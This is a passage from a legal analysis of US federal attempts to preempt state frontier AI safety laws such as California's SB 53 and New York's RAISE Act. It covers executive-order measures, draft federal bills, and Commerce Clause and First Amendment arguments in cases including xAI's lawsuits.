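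In April, the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI Act. The department's press statement did not mention the task force, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out. Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court had ruled on it. In August, the department filed a statement of the federal government's interest supporting xAI against Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images, Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported. Neither filing concerned a frontier AI law.

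#### The Commerce Department's list

The order gave the department 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws. At a minimum, the evaluation had to name laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. SB 53 and its counterparts could fall into the disclosure category. The department missed the March 11 deadline and had not published the evaluation when Jenner & Block wrote about the Colorado case. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of the main federal preemption attempts did not mention an evaluation.

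A list would have no legal force of its own. Its importance is that other parts of the order depend on it.

#### Conditions on grants

States on the list were to lose access to the BEAD money left over after they had paid for new networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". That qualification matters because only Congress, or an agency it has authorized, can attach conditions to federal money. A federal appeals court applied this principle in *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), holding that the president could not withhold grants from cities that refused to help enforce immigration law. The order also required the Commerce Department to explain how conflicting AI laws threaten broadband projects, which looks like an attempt to show the connection that *Dole* requires.

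About $21 billion was at stake. In March the agency that runs the programme postponed its guidance on how states could spend the money and which of them might be ineligible (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In September it assigned some of the money to a new round of bidding and left other uses for later (Neenan, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). At the end of that month, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of it (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). Because of the delay, states could still lose the money but have no clear decision to challenge in court.

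The order also directed every agency to consider attaching similar conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could qualify by promising not to enforce it while it received the money.

#### The communications and trade commissions

The order directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This is the part of the order closest to the frontier AI laws, which consist largely of reporting and disclosure duties. But the FCC's 90 days to open a proceeding begin only when the Commerce Department publishes its list, so the FCC has no deadline until then.

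The FCC would also need authority from Congress to preempt state AI laws. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency cannot preempt state law unless Congress has given it power to act. The FCC's statutes cover communication by wire and radio, which does not include testing AI models for safety.

The FTC had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. On July 1, nearly four months late, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement. The draft describes a law like Colorado's, which the state had already repealed, as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast reported that the statement was still a proposal in late November.

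Even a final statement would only give the commission's opinion, and judges could disagree with it. It would also have little effect on SB 53, because publishing a safety plan does not change a model's answers to users.

The administration has had more success with direct pressure, which cannot preempt a state law but can help persuade legislators not to pass one. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate in 2026 after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

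### From a federal ceiling to a federal floor

In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, but it would leave generally applicable child-protection laws alone, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Companion-chatbot laws might therefore be more likely to survive than frontier laws, although a law written specifically for chatbots is not obviously "generally applicable".

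On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Section 121 would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this could preempt all three frontier laws.

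Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in return, covering transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

In July the two sponsors narrowed the preemption and strengthened the federal rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. States could not impose any "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI.

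In exchange, large developers would face yearly audits and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power no state official has under the three frontier laws. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and enforce the federal duties.

A state might argue from the word "new" that the bill stopped only future laws and left existing ones in force. The sponsor's summary suggests otherwise, but judges would give more weight to the act's wording than to the summary.

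By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Opposition to displacing state laws was growing. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding federal standards that left states free to add their own.

Trahan then changed her approach. According to a November 19 summary, her revised FRONTIER Act adopts "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.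 None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, and none had become law by December 4.

If Congress sets a federal floor that allows stronger state laws, it can be hard to tell which laws are stronger. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours but does not require an audit. If a federal law had a slower deadline but required an audit, a court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the two laws as a whole or one duty at a time. Congress could avoid much of the litigation by specifying which comparison courts should use.

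Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a simple ban on state laws even less likely. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise. A federal floor would now need one too, because President Trump can veto a bill he considers too strict, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

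### One national rule or many state rules

The usual argument for preemption is that companies cannot cope with 50 different sets of rules. S&P Global reported that states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. According to the order, start-ups suffer most because they have fewer lawyers.

This argument is weak for frontier AI. The count of 145 includes AI laws of every kind, while the three frontier laws are nearly identical and mainly affect large companies, which can send one incident report to three offices without much difficulty.

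A better argument for overriding state laws is that one state should not set rules for the whole country. S&P Global quotes a congressional letter complaining that the RAISE Act makes New York a "de facto national regulator", and Frazier raised the same concern about state rules on training. The federal government also has intelligence about foreign attackers and weapons that no state agency can match, and it can negotiate with other countries. These are good reasons for Congress to regulate frontier AI, but they give little support to a moratorium that would leave it unregulated by either the states or Congress.

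Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic reply in a 1932 dissent, writing that a state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. This argument applies imperfectly to AI because if every state's residents use the same model, nobody can compare a state that regulated it with one that did not. Catastrophes may also be too rare to show which law best prevents them.

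States can still find out whether a requirement is workable, and Congress has already borrowed from them. The July FRONTIER Act used the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a very similar definition of catastrophic risk, and a yearly audit like the one in Illinois. Another advantage of starting with states is that they can change their laws independently. Colorado was able to replace its AI Act within two years without the agreement of the other 49.

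The case for preemption therefore depends on what Congress offers in exchange. The July bill would have given developers one set of rules on three subjects and the government the power to stop dangerous models. That is a reasonable trade for three light state laws. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state protections for up to a decade without putting any safety rules in their place.

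## Can courts strike the laws down if Congress does nothing?

A court can strike down a state AI law without waiting for Congress if the law violates the Constitution. Companies' two main arguments are that a law interferes with commerce among the states and that it violates freedom of speech. By early December 2026, no court had accepted either argument against a frontier AI law, and apparently nobody had made either one in court.

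### Three questions about interstate commerce

Courts have inferred from the Commerce Clause a limit on states' interference with interstate commerce, though the clause's text doesn't state one. Under this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts ask whether a state law discriminates against other states' businesses or directly controls conduct elsewhere. If it does neither, they ask whether its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

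Courts nearly always strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce. In *Baldwin v. Seelig* (1935), New York barred the sale of Vermont milk unless the dealer had paid Vermont's farmers New York's minimum price. The rule removed the advantage of buying cheaper milk from Vermont, and the Supreme Court refused to let New York enforce it.

Extraterritoriality is the objection that a state is controlling conduct outside its borders. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices for this reason, as a16z notes. The law governed sales between manufacturers and wholesalers outside Minnesota if the drug eventually reached a Minnesotan.

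The test of burdens and benefits comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state, which would have forced the company to build a $200,000 packing plant it did not need. Arizona wanted to protect the reputation of its growers, and the Court held that this benefit could not justify the burden.

### How the justices divided over pork

California voters approved Proposition 12 in 2018. It bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (Barnett and Blackman, 2023), an edited text of the opinions, gives the producers' estimates of $290 million to $348 million in new investment and a 9.2% rise in costs at the farm.

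Two farming groups sued, and the lower courts dismissed the case before trial. The groups conceded that the law did not discriminate, so they had to rely on extraterritoriality and *Pike*. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), but the justices divided differently on each issue.

| Issue | Vote | Justices who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Is a law almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce in other states? | No, 9–0 | None |
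| Can judges weigh economic burdens against benefits of this kind? | Yes, 6–3 | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
| Had the producers plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Yes, 5–4 | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| Should the case be dismissed? | Yes, 5–4 | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson |

The producers therefore lost under *Pike* even though a majority agreed with them on each issue. Five justices thought the burden was substantial and six thought a court could weigh it, but only four held both views, and both were needed for the claim to survive. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the burden was substantial but saw no way to weigh money against a moral objection to cruelty. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan thought judges could do the weighing but found no substantial burden.

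Both sides of the AI debate have simplified this result. Only four justices found the burden insufficient, and the four dissenters would have sent the case back to a lower court, but the a16z paper states that a majority found the burden insufficient and that the dissenters would have invalidated the law. On the other side, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, which Bullock (2025) wrote for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), summarises the majority as holding that state laws generally survive unless they discriminate on purpose. That is a fair account of the doctrine's core, but six justices kept *Pike* balancing available for some even-handed laws, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a better-drafted challenge to Proposition 12 could succeed.

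### Is training a model like raising a pig?

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, argued in a September 2025 paper that state rules on model development fail the *Pike* test. The paper criticised a California bill, Colorado's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act, which was then still a bill and stricter than the version that became law.

a16z contrasts AI developers with pork producers, who could change all their pens, keep separate herds for California or stop selling there. An AI developer cannot write a safety plan that covers only New York's risks, and the developer of an open-source model cannot keep it out of New York, because anybody can download it and run it there. Nor can a company easily pass its costs on to people who use its model for free. a16z sees little benefit to weigh against these burdens. It argues that a malicious developer could complete all the required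 paperwork and still release something dangerous, while an honest start-up would have less time for ordinary safety problems.

Parts of this argument no longer apply to the RAISE Act. The bill that a16z attacked could have stopped a company from releasing a model, but the final act cannot. Its heaviest duties now apply only to large developers, so most of the start-ups that a16z worries about are exempt from them.

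The point about separate versions is harder to dismiss. Frazier also relied on it when he contrasted pig pens with training runs, but the pork producers had made almost the same complaint. Cuts from one pig go to many states, so they said farmers would have to raise the whole animal to California's standard even if most of the meat was sold elsewhere. Five justices thought the producers' allegations were enough to show a substantial burden. If a state actually dictated how companies train their models, a court that divided the same way would probably go on to weigh the law's benefits.

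Bullock replies that whether safety plans and audits work is a policy judgment that New York's legislature has already made, and that federal courts are unlikely to substitute their own. His best evidence is that the Court in *Pike* expressly distinguished the cantaloupe order from "state legislation in the field of safety". He also quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's remark in *Ross* that such choices usually belong to the people and their representatives, but only two other justices joined that part of the opinion.

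Courts do sometimes strike down safety laws. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to have curved mudguards. At least 45 states allowed straight ones and Arkansas required them, so a truck could not obey both Illinois and Arkansas without stopping to change its mudguards. The evidence also suggested that the curved ones created new hazards.

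Under *Bibb*, a challenge to a frontier AI law might succeed if one state required a training method that another prohibited and the supposed safety benefit turned out to be illusory. The existing laws are far from creating that situation. Bullock is probably right about them, though his argument would be weaker for a law that prescribed how to train a model.

The Cato Institute has proposed an "obstruction doctrine" for these cases, which would focus on whether a state law obstructs interstate commerce. The doctrine is not current law. A judge who applied it would still need to decide whether having to change a national product to satisfy one state counts as an obstruction.

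### Rules that can stop at the state line

In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge blocked a New York law on online material harmful to minors, partly because a website could not keep New Yorkers out, so anyone who published online had to follow the New York law everywhere.

Websites can now usually tell which state a visitor is in, which is called geolocation. Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argued in *State Regulation of Online Behavior* (2023) that geolocation undermines the older reasoning. If a company can cheaply apply New York's rule only to people in New York, the rule does not control what it does in Ohio.

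The argument works well for companion chatbots. An operator can remind every user in New York that the companion is not human, as New York requires, and use a different reminder schedule elsewhere. Some users will disguise their location, but a state can deal with that by requiring only reasonable efforts.

A developer cannot limit its compliance with a state's training rules to that state, because users in every state get the same model. It can use geolocation to block users in a state whose rules it dislikes, and Justice Gorsuch counted leaving California as a real choice for the pork producers. But a developer that releases its model for anyone to download mostly can't leave a state in practice.

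Disclosure duties fall between these cases. A company that publishes a safety plan for California has published it for the whole country, but it does not have to change its product anywhere.

### Applying the questions to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 treats companies alike wherever they are based, and its burden falls heavily on companies based in California. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on behalf of several advocacy groups, accuses the frontier developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies of unfair practices. The first four have their headquarters in California, so it is unlikely that the legislature regulated frontier developers to protect local industry.

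SB 53 is more exposed to an extraterritoriality challenge from an out-of-state developer because it has no clause limiting it to models offered in California. A Texas company that kept its model out of California could object that California was regulating conduct with no connection to the state. A court might well agree, but the natural remedy would be to exempt that company and leave the law in force for everyone else.

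California's SB 53 should pass the *Pike* test easily. Bullock notes that every frontier developer already writes and publishes the kind of safety protocol the law requires. The added cost is therefore likely to be small for companies of this size, and nothing suggests an increase like the 9.2% in *Ross*. In return, the state gets incident reports and can penalise a company that breaks its own promises.

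New York's position is slightly weaker because few of the companies that the RAISE Act covers are based there. Most of the burden falls on out-of-state companies, but that alone is not discrimination. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred oil producers from running petrol stations, even though Maryland had no oil producers and so the ban fell entirely on companies from other states. A challenger would have to show that New York was favouring local rivals, but the act exempts small companies from its heaviest duties wherever they are based.

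New York lacks a political safeguard that California has. The Court observed in *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981) that a law is less likely to be abusive if it also hurts major interests in the state that passed it. OpenAI and Google can lobby in Albany, but New York's legislators represent fewer of the companies' employees than California's do.

The RAISE Act is better protected here because it covers only models with some connection to New York. The a16z paper objects that the Act still applies to a Seattle company if someone else deploys its model in New York, and that the company would have to publish documents about work done entirely outside the state.

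The Seventh Circuit's decision in *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017) gives that complaint some support. The court held that Indiana could set standards for e-cigarette liquid but could not dictate security arrangements at the out-of-state factories that made it. The decision is older than *Ross* and does not bind courts in New York, but it binds federal trial courts in Illinois. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are easier to defend than Indiana's law because they make a developer describe and follow its own security plan. *Legato* would be a serious problem for either state if it prescribed the locks on a data centre in Texas.

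The similarity between the state laws reduces both the burden and the benefit of New York's act, which a court would weigh under *Pike*. A company that already complies with SB 53 has little left to do beyond registering, meeting a shorter reporting deadline and helping to pay for the new state office. But New Yorkers can already read the plan that California makes the company publish, so the act adds less benefit too. New York can answer that it gets its own incident reports and can enforce the duties without depending on California. The act would fail only if the burden were *clearly* excessive relative to the benefit, and it probably is not.

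### What has reached the courts

On April 9, 2026, xAI made the Commerce Clause argument in its suit against Colorado's AI Act. The act, SB 24-205, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and education. According to Jenner & Block, xAI also argued that the act violated free speech and equal protection and was too vague.

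When the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, it argued only that the act violated equal protection. In its view, the act pressured companies to discriminate by race and sex, and allowed them to do so to increase diversity. Its complaint did not mention effects on interstate commerce, although that was one of its task force's listed grounds.

Colorado's officials were not eager to defend the act. xAI's complaint (2026) quotes the attorney general, Phil Weiser, calling the act "really problematic". On April 27 a magistrate judge approved an agreement that Colorado would not enforce it until the court had ruled on the injunction xAI planned to request (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

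The state then repealed the act on May 14 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). HR Dive reported that the agreed order had given xAI 28 days after new legislation or rules to request its injunction or amend its complaint. The lawsuit was still open in October, when the state was preparing rules for the new act (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). The lawsuit may have helped persuade Colorado to change its law, but it produced no known ruling on interstate commerce.

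In July xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on fake-nude technology, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. This time it relied on the First Amendment alone. The judge refused an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge also found no irreparable harm but did not consider whether the ban was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day.

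### Free speech and compulsory disclosure

Frontier AI laws may be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than to a Commerce Clause challenge. They mostly impose duties to publish and report, and freedom of speech includes the freedom not to speak. If a court treats such a duty as a serious burden on speech, it will not apply the lenient review that safety laws usually receive.

States rely on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. It generally allows a state to make a business disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, such as the information on food labels.

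The company xAI is trying to narrow that rule in a challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish general summaries of their training data. It argues that *Zauderer* should cover only disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj (2026) warns in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that accepting that argument would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question. It could also threaten ordinary disclosure rules in finance and environmental protection, which is a good reason to expect judges to resist it. A district court refused to block AB 2013, and by late April xAI had appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

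A challenger could attack SB 53 without asking a court to change *Zauderer*. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses report how their services might expose children to harmful content. The court reasoned that the requirement made companies give opinions on a contested subject. SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and experts disagree about that risk.

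California could reply that a company can test whether its model helps people make a biological weapon, whereas calling a post harmful to children is a judgment about somebody's speech. That reply seems right for test results but weaker for a company's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The duty to report incidents is the easiest to defend, because the reports describe events that have already happened.

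xAI also claims that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation. SB 53 is less vulnerable to such a claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

Chatbot laws can be challenged both for compelling speech and for limiting what a product may produce. FIRE, a free-speech group, compares New York's companion rules with social media laws that courts have blocked. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged Minnesota's compulsory warnings on social media (NetChoice, 2026). *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) reports that the group also sued over New York's warnings in November, objecting that the state was making websites deliver its messages. A notice that a chatbot is not human should be easier to defend than a warning that social media is dangerous, because nobody disputes that the notice is true.

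Whether a state can limit a chatbot's answers depends partly on whether those answers count as protected speech. Character.AI argued that they do when families sued it over harm to children, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that at an early stage of the case. Users may also have their own right to receive the answers, an argument that Bloomberg Government covers in *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. But courts give states more room to protect children. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in 2025, and in June 2026 the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media, a ruling that Masnick and Gellis criticise on Techdirt. California's rule against sexually explicit chatbot images for minors is therefore fairly likely to survive a court challenge.

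Nobody appears to have sued to overturn SB 53, the RAISE Act or a companion-chatbot law. For the frontier laws, this is probably in part because compliance costs large developers little. The law firm Akerman also thinks Illinois designed SB 315, with its disclosures and private audits, to avoid constitutional trouble.

Companies can still sue later, but waiting weakens their case for an emergency order. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so a judge who reasoned like the one in Minnesota would ask why a company had waited so long to challenge it. A challenger has only a few weeks to seek an injunction before the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.
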